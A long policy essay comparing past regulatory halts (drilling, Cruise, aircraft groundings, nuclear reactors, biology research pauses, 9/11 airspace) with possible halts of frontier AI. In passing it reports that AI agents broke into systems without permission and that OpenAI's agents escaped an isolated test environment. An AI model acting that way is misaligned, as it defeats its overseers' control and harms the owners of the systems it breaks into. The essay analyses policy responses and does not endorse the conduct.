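On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers, and oil poured from the well for nearly three months. The US Interior Department leases the seabed to oil companies and issues their drilling permits. *Administrative law and the Deepwater Horizon disaster* (Schiff, 2010) explains that the department can also halt work that creates an unacceptable risk of serious or irreparable harm. On May 28, 38 days after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month halt to the drilling of new wells in more than 500 feet of water. The order stopped work at 33 wells, most of them unconnected to BP, the company behind the spill. Wells that were already producing oil kept producing.

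Companies that serve the rigs, led by Hornbeck Offshore Services, challenged the moratorium in court. One group of plaintiffs employed more than 10,000 people, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order and Reasons* (2010). Judge Martin Feldman blocked it on June 22. He asked whether all airplanes were a danger because one was. He found that the department had probably acted arbitrarily, because nothing showed that it had weighed safety against developing the leases or considered alternatives, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Hornbeck Offshore Servs. v. Salazar* (2010).

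Supporters of the moratorium used aviation to argue the opposite. In Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, the environmental lawyer David Guest said that if a 747 crashed, the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it knew why. The comparison is imperfect because all 747s share a basic design, while the 33 wells had different owners, crews and geology. But other rigs relied on the same kind of blowout preventer, the huge stack of valves that had failed to seal BP's well. Salazar's first order halted drilling based on water depth, which made this connection hard to see.

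An appeals court refused on July 8 to reinstate the first moratorium, so Salazar issued a better-drafted one on July 12. It applied to rigs according to the type of blowout preventer they used, and it stopped much the same work. Few companies, if any, had resumed drilling in the meantime, since a deepwater well is too expensive to start when another order may be days away. Feldman later held the department in contempt over the second moratorium, according to the Environmental Law Reporter, but an appeals court overturned that finding in 2012.

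Salazar lifted the moratorium on October 12, 2010, about seven weeks early. Drilling did not restart then, because companies now had to show that they could contain a runaway well on the seabed, and the industry was still building the equipment. The department issued its first deepwater drilling permit under the new rules on February 28, 2011, so the halt lasted nine months in practice, although the moratorium lasted only four and a half. A halt to AI development could easily outlast an official moratorium in the same way. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, for example, companies would still need approval for their models after the pause ended, and the new agency responsible may be slow to give it at first.

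American limits on offshore leasing have lasted far longer. In January 1969 a blowout off Santa Barbara covered California's beaches in oil. The federal government soon let drilling resume on existing leases there, but California stopped leasing in its own waters that year, and new federal leases remained politically difficult for decades. In 1981 Congress barred the Interior Department from spending money on new leases off part of the state, and it later extended the ban to most of the Atlantic and Pacific coasts. Congress renewed the ban every year until 2008, when petrol prices had become a bigger political problem than spills.

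Part of the reason is that a leasing ban doesn't stop rigs that are already working. In 2010, Gulf crews and shipyards were losing income every day, so they had an obvious reason to sue. Most of the people who might have worked on a platform off California in 1995 never knew they had missed the chance, while coastal residents knew what they were protecting. A freeze on new AI data centres would be somewhat similar to a leasing ban, although construction firms would object loudly. A ban on models that don't exist yet would be even more similar. Such measures might last longer than the withdrawal of a popular chatbot, whose users would complain the same day.

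### Cruise

On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

Twenty-two days after the accident, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, with immediate effect and no end date. The department considered the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting their safety. It said the company had first shown it a video that ended before the car dragged the pedestrian. Cruise said it had shown the full video. Lawyers hired by Cruise to investigate later attributed much of the discrepancy to a poor internet connection, but they also criticised the company's leaders for poor judgement and hostility towards regulators.

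Cruise took all its driverless cars off American roads within two days of the order. In November, about five weeks after the accident, it dealt with the technical fault by recalling all 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. The department told Cruise what it had to do to apply for reinstatement, but a software update could not restore officials' confidence in the company. Cruise began driving again in other states in 2024 with a human behind the wheel. That December its majority owner, General Motors, stopped funding robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion on them.

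The suspension was one of several causes. Cruise had been losing enormous sums, and General Motors blamed the cost of expansion and a crowded market. But its rival Waymo had kept its permits and spent those fourteen months attracting passengers. A company that causes a temporary halt in its industry can therefore be shut out permanently. An AI developer that lost its best model for a year would be in a similar position, since its competitors would release several better ones in that time.

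### How far frontier AI resembles an airliner

Licences gave these regulators a quick way to stop operations. An airliner's type certificate also comes with published design standards, so McDonnell Douglas knew broadly what it had to show before its aircraft could fly again. The United States has no such certificate for frontier models. The Commerce Department still stopped Fable 5 quickly, but it never published a test for the model's return. Licensing might therefore speed up restarts more than shutdowns.

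The power to suspend a licence is also of limited use if officials cannot justify how broadly they apply it. Every 737 MAX had MCAS, so a fault in that system affected the whole fleet. Copies of an AI model are even more alike, so withdrawing all of them after one serious failure would be easy to defend. Stopping every company's frontier work would be much closer to the drilling moratorium. A judge would probably ask why one developer's accident shows that its competitors are dangerous, and officials would need to identify something the companies have in common, as Salazar did with blowout preventers. The incidents of summer 2026 would help officials make that case, because agents from several developers broke into systems without permission.

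Regulators could also count the machines they were stopping. Eight American airlines had 138 DC-10s, for example, and could not hide any of them. A closed model is even easier to stop, because nearly all its copies run on machines that the developer owns or rents. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline worldwide in an evening. An open-weight model is harder to stop because nobody knows how many copies exist.

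The FAA's orders also allowed flights without passengers, and McDonnell Douglas used instrumented DC-10s to measure stresses on the pylons while the fleet was grounded. An AI order could include a similar exception. If it forbade all inference on a model, the developer could not reproduce the failure or test a repair, so officials would do better to forbid public use and let a small team run the model under supervision.

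Passengers could still fly on other planes when the DC-10 was grounded, but the grounding cost airlines an estimated $5 million a day, according to Time, and one airline searched the world unsuccessfully for spare jets, according to The Press' *DC 10 ban may be lifted today* (1979). Officials have grounded every airliner in the United States only once, for a few days after the attacks of September 2001. Customers of a single AI company can also switch to a competitor, often within hours. If the government stopped all frontier models, they would have to use older or weaker ones. That would be tolerable for someone drafting emails but much worse for a company that had built its products around the latest agents. The effect also depends on how long a product has been in use. The MAX had been in service for less than two years and airlines still had plenty of older 737s, whereas Fable 5 had been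 on sale for three days.

Foreign regulators would probably have less influence over an American AI halt than they had over the grounding of the MAX. American manufacturers cannot easily sell their planes abroad unless other countries accept the FAA's certificates, and no AI regulator depends on foreign trust in this way. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, other European regulators opened inquiries but did not block it. Washington would find it harder to ignore several large markets if they acted within three days, as they did against the MAX.

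Frontier AI compares least favourably with aircraft on repairs. Inspectors can find a cracked pylon with a magnifying glass, and engineers can trace a software fault like the one in MCAS to particular lines of code. Nobody can yet reliably locate a harmful tendency spread across the billions of numbers in a model. But regulators sometimes lift a grounding before the cause is known. The FAA grounded the Boeing 787 in January 2013 after its batteries overheated, and let it fly again about three months later, although investigators still did not know why they had overheated. Boeing had put each battery in a steel box that could contain a fire and vent the smoke outside. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 was a similar repair, since it left the underlying model's hacking skill in place. Containment is much harder for an agent that acts by itself, and OpenAI's agents got out of the isolated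 test environment that was meant to contain them.

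## Why did reactors restart in some countries and close for good in others?

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, but most other American reactors kept running. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, every reactor in Japan went offline within fourteen months, and fewer than a third have restarted. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023 without having had an accident. Writers on AI policy often cite these cases, along with Chernobyl, as evidence of what a disaster would do to AI. The severity of the accident explains little of the difference in outcomes. It mattered more whether reactors could keep running until someone stopped them or needed permission to restart.

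### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a cooling fault and operator errors melted part of the core of Three Mile Island's second reactor. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left the area, according to The Option Space, a newsletter that has compared past disasters with possible AI ones. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a cover-up, had opened twelve days earlier and added to the alarm.

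The next day, a local environmental group asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to suspend the licence of every pressurised water reactor, the most common American type. The group argued that the accident had invalidated the safety evaluations behind those licences, according to Denton (1979), in *Suspension of All Operating Licenses (Generic Letter 79-64)*. The NRC acted more narrowly, concentrating on Three Mile Island and the few other plants with reactors from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. Those other plants shut down for modifications and then restarted.

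The NRC also stopped licensing new plants. Records released by the NRC (2024) show that by December correspondents were urging it to reconsider. President Carter had meanwhile appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate the accident. Its October report severely criticised operator training and the NRC's own habits but did not call for a halt to licensing, to the industry's relief, according to *Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, a column on the website of the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. The NRC resumed licensing for low-power tests in February 1980, and in August it issued its first full-power licence since the accident. Over the next nine years it licensed more than forty other reactors, most of which had been under construction in 1979.

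Those reactors had to meet new rules on training, emergency planning and control room design. In December 1979 the industry also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shows each owner how its performance compares with the others'. Owners had a strong motive to take this seriously, because an accident at one company could ruin them all.

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC did not approve construction of another new reactor until 2012. But the industry was in trouble well before the accident. Utilities had already cancelled many planned plants, as AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) notes. Growth in electricity demand had slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates greatly raised the cost of projects that took a decade to build. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1975 and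 1978. The accident added to costs and delays, which made a recovery less likely, but there would probably have been a long gap without it.

The new rules also gave local politicians a way to stop a plant, because a reactor now needed a workable evacuation plan. On Long Island, the county and the state refused to take part in one for the Shoreham plant, which had cost more than $5 billion. In 1989, its owner agreed to close it before it had operated commercially.

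In July 1979, the NRC ordered Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor to stay shut indefinitely, after Pennsylvania's governor opposed a restart, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *Incident Chronology at TMI from NRC*. Hearings and lawsuits kept it shut until October 1985. It then ran until 2019, when its owner closed it because it was losing money. The NRC is now reviewing plans to restart it, and Microsoft has agreed to buy its electricity to match what Microsoft's data centres use.

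### Chernobyl

The explosion at Chernobyl's fourth reactor on April 26, 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. By late September, governments had adopted two conventions. One requires countries to warn promptly of a nuclear accident that could affect their neighbours, and the other sets out how countries can request and provide help.

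Treaties usually take years. The Option Space attributes the speed of these two to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body in the United Nations system. The United States and the Soviet Union were both already members, whereas either might have suspected a trap in a conference called by the other. The agency also employed nuclear experts and treaty drafters, and in the two years before the accident it had published voluntary guidelines on warnings and assistance that negotiators could build on. Three Mile Island had produced no treaty, largely because its damage stayed inside one country.

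The conventions were also easy to sign because they did not require anyone to close a reactor. The Soviet Union restarted two of Chernobyl's three surviving reactors within eight months and the third in December 1987, after changes to make the design less unstable. Ukraine's parliament later voted to close the plant and banned new reactors, but reversed both decisions in 1993 during a severe energy shortage. Ukraine closed Chernobyl's last reactor in December 2000 under an agreement with Western governments that promised money for replacement power. *Global Nuclear Power Fleet* (Grout, 2026) lists seven reactors of the same type still in service in October 2026.

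Italy, more than a thousand kilometres from Chernobyl, gave up nuclear power much sooner. Voters backed restrictions on it in a referendum in November 1987, and the last Italian reactor closed in 1990. This was comparatively easy because Italy had only three working reactors, supplying less than 5% of its electricity. In a second referendum, three months after Fukushima, voters rejected a plan to return to nuclear power. According to *Максимум со времён Чернобыля* (2026), a report from a Russian technology site, Italy has now allowed new reactors, and Sweden and Belgium have dropped their plans for a complete exit.

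### Japan's idle reactors

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that cooled the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down. Nobody ordered the whole Japanese fleet to close, but reactors there have to stop for inspection roughly every thirteen months, and after the accident local leaders would not agree to let them restart. Prime Minister Naoto Kan also asked a company to shut down the Hamaoka plant, which sits in an earthquake zone, and the company complied even though he had no legal power to order it. The last working reactor stopped in May 2012, leaving Japan without nuclear power for the first time in 42 years. Before the accident, reactors had supplied about 30% of its electricity.

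Two reactors restarted that summer as an emergency measure and shut down again the following year. By then Japan had a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, with much stricter standards on earthquakes, tsunamis and terrorism. To restart a reactor, a company must get the regulator's approval for its design changes, construction plans and operating rules, and then pass inspections. In practice, it also needs the consent of local governments. Companies treat that consent as binding, although legally it is not, according to JAIF's *Current Status of Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2026), a table published by the industry's trade association.

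The first reactor to pass through the new system restarted in August 2015. Fifteen of the 33 reactors that could still operate had restarted by late November 2026, according to UA.News' *TEPCO delays reactor restart at world's largest nuclear plant*. Restarted reactors still stop for inspections, so fewer than fifteen generate power on any given day. On August 7, twelve of the fifteen were running. Companies have permanently closed another 21 commercial reactors since the accident, ten of them at Fukushima's two plants.

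The sixth reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, shows how long a restart can take. The regulator approved its design in December 2017. It then banned the plant's owner, TEPCO, which also ran Fukushima Daiichi, from operating the plant until the end of 2023 because of security failures. The prefecture's governor did not agree to a restart until November 2025, and the reactor started up in January 2026. TEPCO had hoped to restart the seventh reactor in 2029 but has found a problem with the concrete in a structure that must withstand an aircraft crash.

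Japan's national politicians have mostly wanted reactors to restart faster. The Liberal Democratic Party, which favours nuclear power, returned to government in December 2012. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the prime minister announced that up to sixteen reactors would be running by summer 2023, but the industry missed the target, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*. In its 2025 energy plan, the government called for the greatest possible use of existing reactors, partly because it expected AI data centres to need more electricity. In 2026, it emerged that the owner of the Hamaoka plant had falsified earthquake data. In September the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026), and the scandal revived public distrust of the whole industry.

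### Germany's exit

Germany decided to give up nuclear power before the Fukushima accident. In 2002 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law that let each plant produce a fixed amount of additional electricity before closing. In late 2010, three months before the accident, Angela Merkel's conservative-liberal coalition extended the plants' lives by an average of twelve years despite large protests.

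Merkel's government announced a three-month moratorium on reactors that had started operating in or before 1980. The federal environment ministry asked the states to order the shutdowns, and the plants shut within days. An election was due that month in Baden-Württemberg, which conservatives had governed for almost six decades. They lost, and the Greens led a state government for the first time. In June the federal parliament voted by 513 to 79 to phase out all reactors by the end of 2022, and those under the moratorium never restarted.

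Courts later ruled on both the moratorium and the law. RWE, which owned the Biblis plant, challenged the moratorium order, and a court in Hesse found it illegal in February 2013. The federal administrative court let the ruling stand because the state had not consulted RWE first, according to World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*. By then the 2011 law had closed Biblis, so RWE could seek damages but could not restart its reactors. Another company, EnBW, had doubted that the order was legal but announced in April 2011 that it would not challenge it. A court rejected its €261 million claim partly for that reason, according to DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case*.

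In 2016 Germany's constitutional court upheld most of the law. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), the judges accepted that Fukushima had revealed no new danger in German reactors, but said that parliament could still act on the public's greater awareness of the risk. The American judge who blocked the deepwater drilling moratorium in 2010 gave officials far less leeway, partly because that case concerned a government department's decision, while the German court was reviewing an act of parliament.

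Germany's constitutional court found that some companies deserved compensation. They had lost part of the production the 2002 law had promised them, and some had invested in their plants during the few months when longer reactor lifetimes were in force. In 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.4 billion in exchange for the companies dropping their lawsuits, according to the German government's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power*. The Swedish state company Vattenfall got €1.4 billion of it, according to S&P Global.

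Germany's government at first ruled out running reactors beyond 2022. After Russia cut gas supplies to Europe, Germany kept its last three reactors running until April 15, 2023, three and a half months longer than planned.

### Why the outcomes differed

Public opinion before the accident probably mattered most in Germany. The anti-nuclear movement there dated from the 1970s, had helped to create the Green Party and had already won a phase-out law. In the weeks after Fukushima, Merkel could largely return to the phase-out policy she had just abandoned. Most Japanese people had accepted nuclear power before 2011 and turned against it afterwards, but they kept electing a party that supported it. Public opposition in Japan seems to have had its effect mainly through governors and courts. In 2016, for example, a district judge shut down a working reactor that the regulator had approved.

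The German exit lasted partly because no large party in parliament was left to campaign for a reversal. The Social Democrats and Greens had wanted the exit for years, and the conservatives and liberals later joined them. The decision had also become law, so restoring the reactors would have needed a new majority in parliament, whereas a minister can simply let a moratorium lapse.

The supply of other energy explains only some of these decisions. It fits Italy, which had little nuclear power to lose, and Germany, which got roughly a fifth of its power from reactors and had plenty of coal. It also fits France, which relied on reactors for about three quarters of its electricity in 2011 and kept them. But Japan let its reactors stand idle and paid heavily for imported gas, even though it depended on nuclear power more than Germany did and had very little fuel of its own. Energy shortages seem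 to matter more later, when they give politicians a reason to reverse a shutdown. Shortages led Ukraine to keep Chernobyl's remaining reactors open in 1993, and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, connects the restart at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa to demand for electricity during an oil crisis.

Whether reactors needed approval to run best explains the contrast between Japan and the United States. American reactors kept their licences after Three Mile Island, so their opponents had to persuade the NRC to act. In Japan, reactors stopped automatically for inspections, and their supporters had to persuade the regulator, the governor and sometimes a judge to let them restart. Any one of these could keep a reactor off by refusing. The few American plants that needed approval, such as Shoreham and the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, faced obstacles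 much like those in Japan.

### What carries over to AI

Like the owners of working reactors in 1979, American AI companies can keep operating unless somebody orders them to stop. Their models run without a licence and never have to stop for an inspection, so they could not all shut down by default the way Japan's reactors did. But if Congress created a licensing system, a regulator could hold up the industry by approving nothing new. This would hurt AI companies far sooner than it hurt utilities, because a reactor can earn money for sixty years, while a leading AI model is usually out of date within a year.

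The number of people who must agree to a restart would also matter. The commerce secretary could lift the controls on Fable 5 by himself. Sanders's data-centre moratorium would be closer to the Japanese system, since ending it would take several acts of Congress. Local vetoes over reactors have a partial counterpart, since a town can often refuse permission for a new data centre but has no say over which models run in an existing one.

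No country has enacted a plan to give up frontier AI that a frightened government could revive, as Germany had with its 2002 law to phase out nuclear power. AI also has no equivalent yet of the German Greens, a party that grew out of opposition to nuclear power and has governed a large country. The bills before Congress could partly serve the purpose of an enacted plan, because a drafted text saves time in a crisis. But American politicians would be imposing new terms on the industry, whereas Merkel was returning to a settlement that the nuclear industry had already negotiated.

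AI differs from nuclear power mainly in being harder to replace. When Germany closed its reactors, its factories got the same electricity from other sources at a higher price. A country that halted frontier models would have no equal substitute at home, and foreign models would keep improving, so pressure to end the halt would probably build within months. Restarting would also be physically easier, because a company can store a model's weights indefinitely at almost no cost, while nobody can switch a dismantled reactor back on.

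For the same reason, the Biblis case should worry AI companies more than it worried utilities. RWE needed almost two years to prove that a three-month order was illegal. If an AI developer took two years to win a similar case, it could sell its model again, but hardly anyone would still want it.

The AI industry has begun to copy the American response to Three Mile Island. The outside audits in the White House accord somewhat resemble the inspections that the utilities' own institute carried out at their plants. But that institute was backed by a government regulator that could shut the plants down.

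The conventions that countries adopted after Chernobyl have no close counterpart in AI, although OpenAI's slow warning to Australia about the Medicare breach suggests that one would be useful. A duty to warn other countries promptly would be relatively easy to accept because it would not require anyone to stop work. But no international body has both the United States and China as members and a technical staff that both trust to investigate an AI accident, and building one could take years.

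## How did pauses in biological research begin and end?

Biologists have several times paused experiments that nobody had yet done. These pauses are closer to halting the development of a new AI model than government shutdowns of airliners and reactors, which were already in service. Scientists called the 1974 and 2012 pauses themselves, and both ended within about a year. The US government imposed two later pauses by withholding research money. The first began in 2014 and lasted more than three years. The second began in May 2025, and the affected projects were still on hold in autumn 2026.

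### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists in California learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Some of their colleagues feared that bacteria carrying genes linked to cancer or antibiotic resistance might escape. In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the experiments that worried them most until somebody had assessed the hazards or found a way to contain them. The letter had no legal force, but laboratories around the world appear to have complied.

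In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what should follow the pause. They agreed to replace it, after about seven months, with graded containment. Researchers could do low-risk work in an ordinary laboratory, but riskier work would need more secure rooms and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside. A few experiments would stay off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this scheme into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

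Scientists had several reasons to comply. The letter's signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the technique and would have to stop using it themselves. Few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders knew one another. An academic who broke the pause could hardly have published the result without admitting it. The pause was also narrow enough to leave most biologists with plenty to do. Many feared that Congress would write harsher rules if they did nothing. Little money was at stake yet, since Genentech, the first company built on the technique, opened only in 1976.

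The open letter of March 2023, which asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause, had almost none of these advantages. Most of its signers did not run a frontier laboratory, and one of them, Elon Musk, founded a company to build frontier models that same year. A company can also train a model in private and profit from it without publishing its methods.

Despite the national guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments within its limits in July 1976. It let them go ahead seven months later, after a panel of residents recommended a few extra precautions. The halt evidently did the city no lasting harm, since it later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Congress debated several bills but passed none, and NIH loosened its guidelines as years passed without a serious accident.

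### The flu researchers' pause

In 2011 a Dutch team and an American team altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US government's biosecurity advisers at first wanted the teams to leave key details out of their papers. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams, announced a 60-day pause in this work so that governments could discuss the risks.

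Sixty days proved far too short, and the pause became what Akst, in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, calls a year-long moratorium. When the researchers ended it in January 2013, scientists could resume work only in countries that had settled their safety rules. Those in the United States, or working abroad with US funding, had to wait until the US government decided what it would fund.

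### Three years without new money

In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and avian flu (Steenhuysen, 2017, *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs*). On October 17, the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function research (work that gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities) that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread.

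The accidents had happened outside gain-of-function experiments, but they showed that even high-security laboratories make basic mistakes, so officials stopped the work in which a similar mistake could be most disastrous. An AI accident could have the same effect. If an AI system in a hospital failed because of careless testing, for example, officials might conclude that the industry was too careless to be trusted with more powerful models and stop the next generation.

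The order surprised many researchers and left them unsure how to proceed, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. The order blocked only new funding. Officials could only encourage scientists to stop existing projects, whoever funded them, BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014) reported.

The pause would end when the government adopted a new policy on such research, which officials expected in 2015, according to BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014). NIH did not lift the pause until December 19, 2017, when the health department published a framework requiring an expert panel to review the riskiest proposals.

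The researchers could do nothing to meet this return condition themselves. They had to wait for officials to finish a document, whereas Boeing could work on its software while the 737 MAX was grounded. Officials were under little pressure to hurry, because the pause affected only 21 projects at first and NIH made exceptions for ten of them. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that NIH's director, Francis Collins, said the new policy was not a big change, since the agency had kept funding some of these experiments throughout. Officials would face far more pressure to finish their rules during a pause on frontier AI, because it would cost companies billions of dollars a month.

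### The 2025 order

The Covid pandemic, which some people blame on a laboratory leak, revived the argument. In 2024 the Biden administration wrote a broader policy, and universities prepared for it to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump ordered his officials to replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

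Trump's order also suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the replacement policy was ready, and gave officials 120 days to write it (White House, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, 2025). NIH ended support for such projects in China and other countries where it considered oversight inadequate, and suspended the rest. This time it refused to consider exceptions (NIH, *Implementation Update*, 2025).

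The new policy was due in early September 2025. Officials dated it July 20, 2026, and published it eight days later, more than ten months late. The policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), extended the suspension until funding agencies issue their own guidance and set up an independent body to review proposals. The review body was due by mid-October. The deadline for the guidance is unclear, because one passage gives agencies until mid-November and another until January 2027.

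In September 2026, sixteen months after the order, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the flagged research as paused. About 40 projects were waiting, according to an article that month on the Chinese news site Huxiu. A November 17 summary of the policy by the law firm Jones Day (2026) does not mention a restart.

Some of the suspended projects will not resume. Once the conditions are met, the government will permanently refuse to fund dangerous gain-of-function research. Borderline projects can get federal money only if the review body finds that they fall outside the definition. For some researchers, the formally temporary suspension will have been the first stage of a ban. Something similar could happen to AI developers under the Sanders–Casar bill, whose ban on superintelligence would outlast its pause.

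### What the pauses achieved

Asilomar has the best reputation of these episodes. It produced rules that officials could relax as they learned more, and NIH proposed replacing its guidelines only in August 2026, after nearly 50 years. But James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it and thought the danger had been imaginary. The lack of accidents doesn't show whether he was right, because either careful containment or the absence of any hazard could explain it. The pause imposed a small enough burden to be a reasonable precaution either way.

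The 2014 pause achieved less, producing a procedure but little agreement after three years of deliberation. Experts welcomed the 2017 framework but said it left important questions open, such as how to publish the results of risky work responsibly, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. Within about a year, officials had approved new flu experiments by both teams whose work had started the controversy. Other scientists still doubted that the benefits of such research justified the risks, and the government has since replaced the framework twice.

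Critics say the 2025 suspension stopped much research that was never dangerous. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among the more than 40 that NIH suspended. Most of the 22 used common techniques to study how the bacterium already resists drugs or the immune system. The group cites a Washington Post report that a senior NIH official added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies to the list after the agency's own reviewers had judged them safe. The group has an interest in this funding, but tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it, so it was an odd target for a policy meant to prevent catastrophes.

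Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long warned about risky experiments, welcomes the 2026 policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, partly because it lets reviewers judge borderline cases instead of relying on a fixed list. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who called the 2014 pause "really excellent news", is less sure about the new policy. According to the article on Huxiu, he said it could turn out to be either too lax or too strict. His doubts are telling because he has wanted tighter rules for more than a decade. A vague definition and the refusal of exceptions seem to have caused most of the loss of research, and a narrower pause could have avoided much of it.

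There is less evidence on whether pauses drive work elsewhere. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria took its experiment to a high-security laboratory in England, because the NIH guidelines demanded stricter containment than it had at home. Genentech and its academic partners made the insulin first, using synthetic DNA, which faced lighter restrictions. Nobody knows how much virus research moved after 2014, because the government did not systematically track research it did not fund.

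### The limits of withholding money

A government can stop research it pays for by withholding the next payment, without a new law, a court order or an inspector. It can also attach conditions to its money, and these can cover much more than the projects it funds. Under the 2026 policy, an institution that takes any federal money for life sciences must check all its biological research and report risky projects paid for by others. If it breaks the rules, it can lose its federal funding for up to five years, which few universities could afford.

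The government has much less power over a company with no federal grants. The United States has no general law on laboratory safety, according to the Congressional Research Service. The main binding programme, which Congress expanded after the anthrax letters of 2001, covers only listed pathogens and toxins. Trump's 2025 order gave officials 180 days to produce a strategy for privately funded research and to propose any legislation it needed. In the July 2026 policy, officials still promised that a working group would explore the matter, and they acknowledged in a footnote that stopping all such research in the country would require a new law.

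Funding gives the American government even less control over research abroad. After the pandemic began, the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which had received NIH funding, refused to cooperate with its American research partner, and investigators could not get records that might have helped explain the virus's origin, according to The Economist's *America has slashed funding for biomedical science abroad*. NIH has since cut the number of grants with a foreign component by 38%. This reduces the risk that American money will fund an accident abroad, but it also reduces whatever influence the funding provided.

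### What would replace grants in AI?

Frontier AI developers get their money from investors, customers and, in Google's case, a very profitable parent company. The US government can refuse to buy from them, but that is a weak threat. The Pentagon's "supply-chain risk" label did not stop Anthropic from releasing Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A developer might accept audits or report incidents to win federal contracts, much as universities set up safety committees to get grants, but it is unlikely to stop training its next model for them.

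Investors could do far more damage by refusing to pay for new data centres. They might refuse after a terrible accident, particularly if they expected lawsuits, but no official could decide when they stopped funding or what would make them resume.

Compute is the closest equivalent to a research grant. If cloud providers cut off OpenAI or Anthropic, the company's training would stop, just as a virologist's project stops without funding. But NIH was withholding its own money, whereas a government that told Microsoft to cut off OpenAI would be interfering in a contract between two private companies. The government would need legal authority, and either company could sue. Google would be even harder to stop this way because it does not depend on rented computers.

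Officials would also have to decide which AI research to exempt. Developers run hacking tests, like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach, partly to find out whether a model is safe to release. A halt with no exceptions on research into dangerous abilities would stop those tests, and developers would know less about their models when the halt ended.

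## What was restricted after attacks and computer failures?

US officials closed the country's airspace within hours of the attacks of September 11, 2001, and airlines began flying again two days later. No government has ever shut down software that way. Malicious programs in 2017 and a faulty update in 2024 did billions of dollars of damage, but officials did not order computers to be turned off. The anthrax letters of 2001 and the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 led to lasting rules but no long halts.

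### The closure of American airspace

After a second hijacked airliner hit the World Trade Center at 9:03 a.m., the FAA forbade all civilian take-offs nationwide, which it had never done before. A third plane struck the Pentagon at 9:37, and the agency told all aircraft in the air, more than 4,500, to land at the nearest airport. *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021) reports that the sky was clear of commercial and private flights by 12:16 p.m.

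The FAA had to stop all flights because it could not tell which other ones had hijackers on board. It had found no fault in any aircraft. It had clear authority to act, because federal law allows it to restrict civil flights for national security alone.

That evening the government said that flights would stay grounded "until at least tomorrow afternoon", according to the *Statement of Secretary of Transportation Norman Y. Mineta* (2001). When the deadline came, officials let diverted passengers finish their journeys but otherwise kept the airspace closed indefinitely. They reopened it at 11 a.m. on September 13. PBS's *Airspace Reopened on Case-by-Case Basis* (2001) reports that each airport could resume service once it had adopted stricter security, including a ban on knives and an end to kerbside check-in. Airports could meet these conditions in a day or two, and nobody had to prove that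 another hijacking was impossible. Within two weeks of the attacks, Congress had promised the airlines $5 billion in compensation and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees.

Passengers still live with the security rules introduced after the September 11 attacks, and the airspace around Washington never fully reopened. Reagan National Airport stayed closed to airlines for three weeks. Three small airports in Maryland stayed shut to private pilots until February 2002, and then reopened under such demanding rules that traffic at one of them, College Park, fell by 92%. Officials called College Park open with certain restrictions, but its director, quoted in *Restrictions and Regulations* by Chan of the FAA's history office, said, "Our pilots say it is closed with certain exceptions." Private planes could not use Reagan National again until 2005, and then only 48 a day were allowed, each with an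 armed guard on board.

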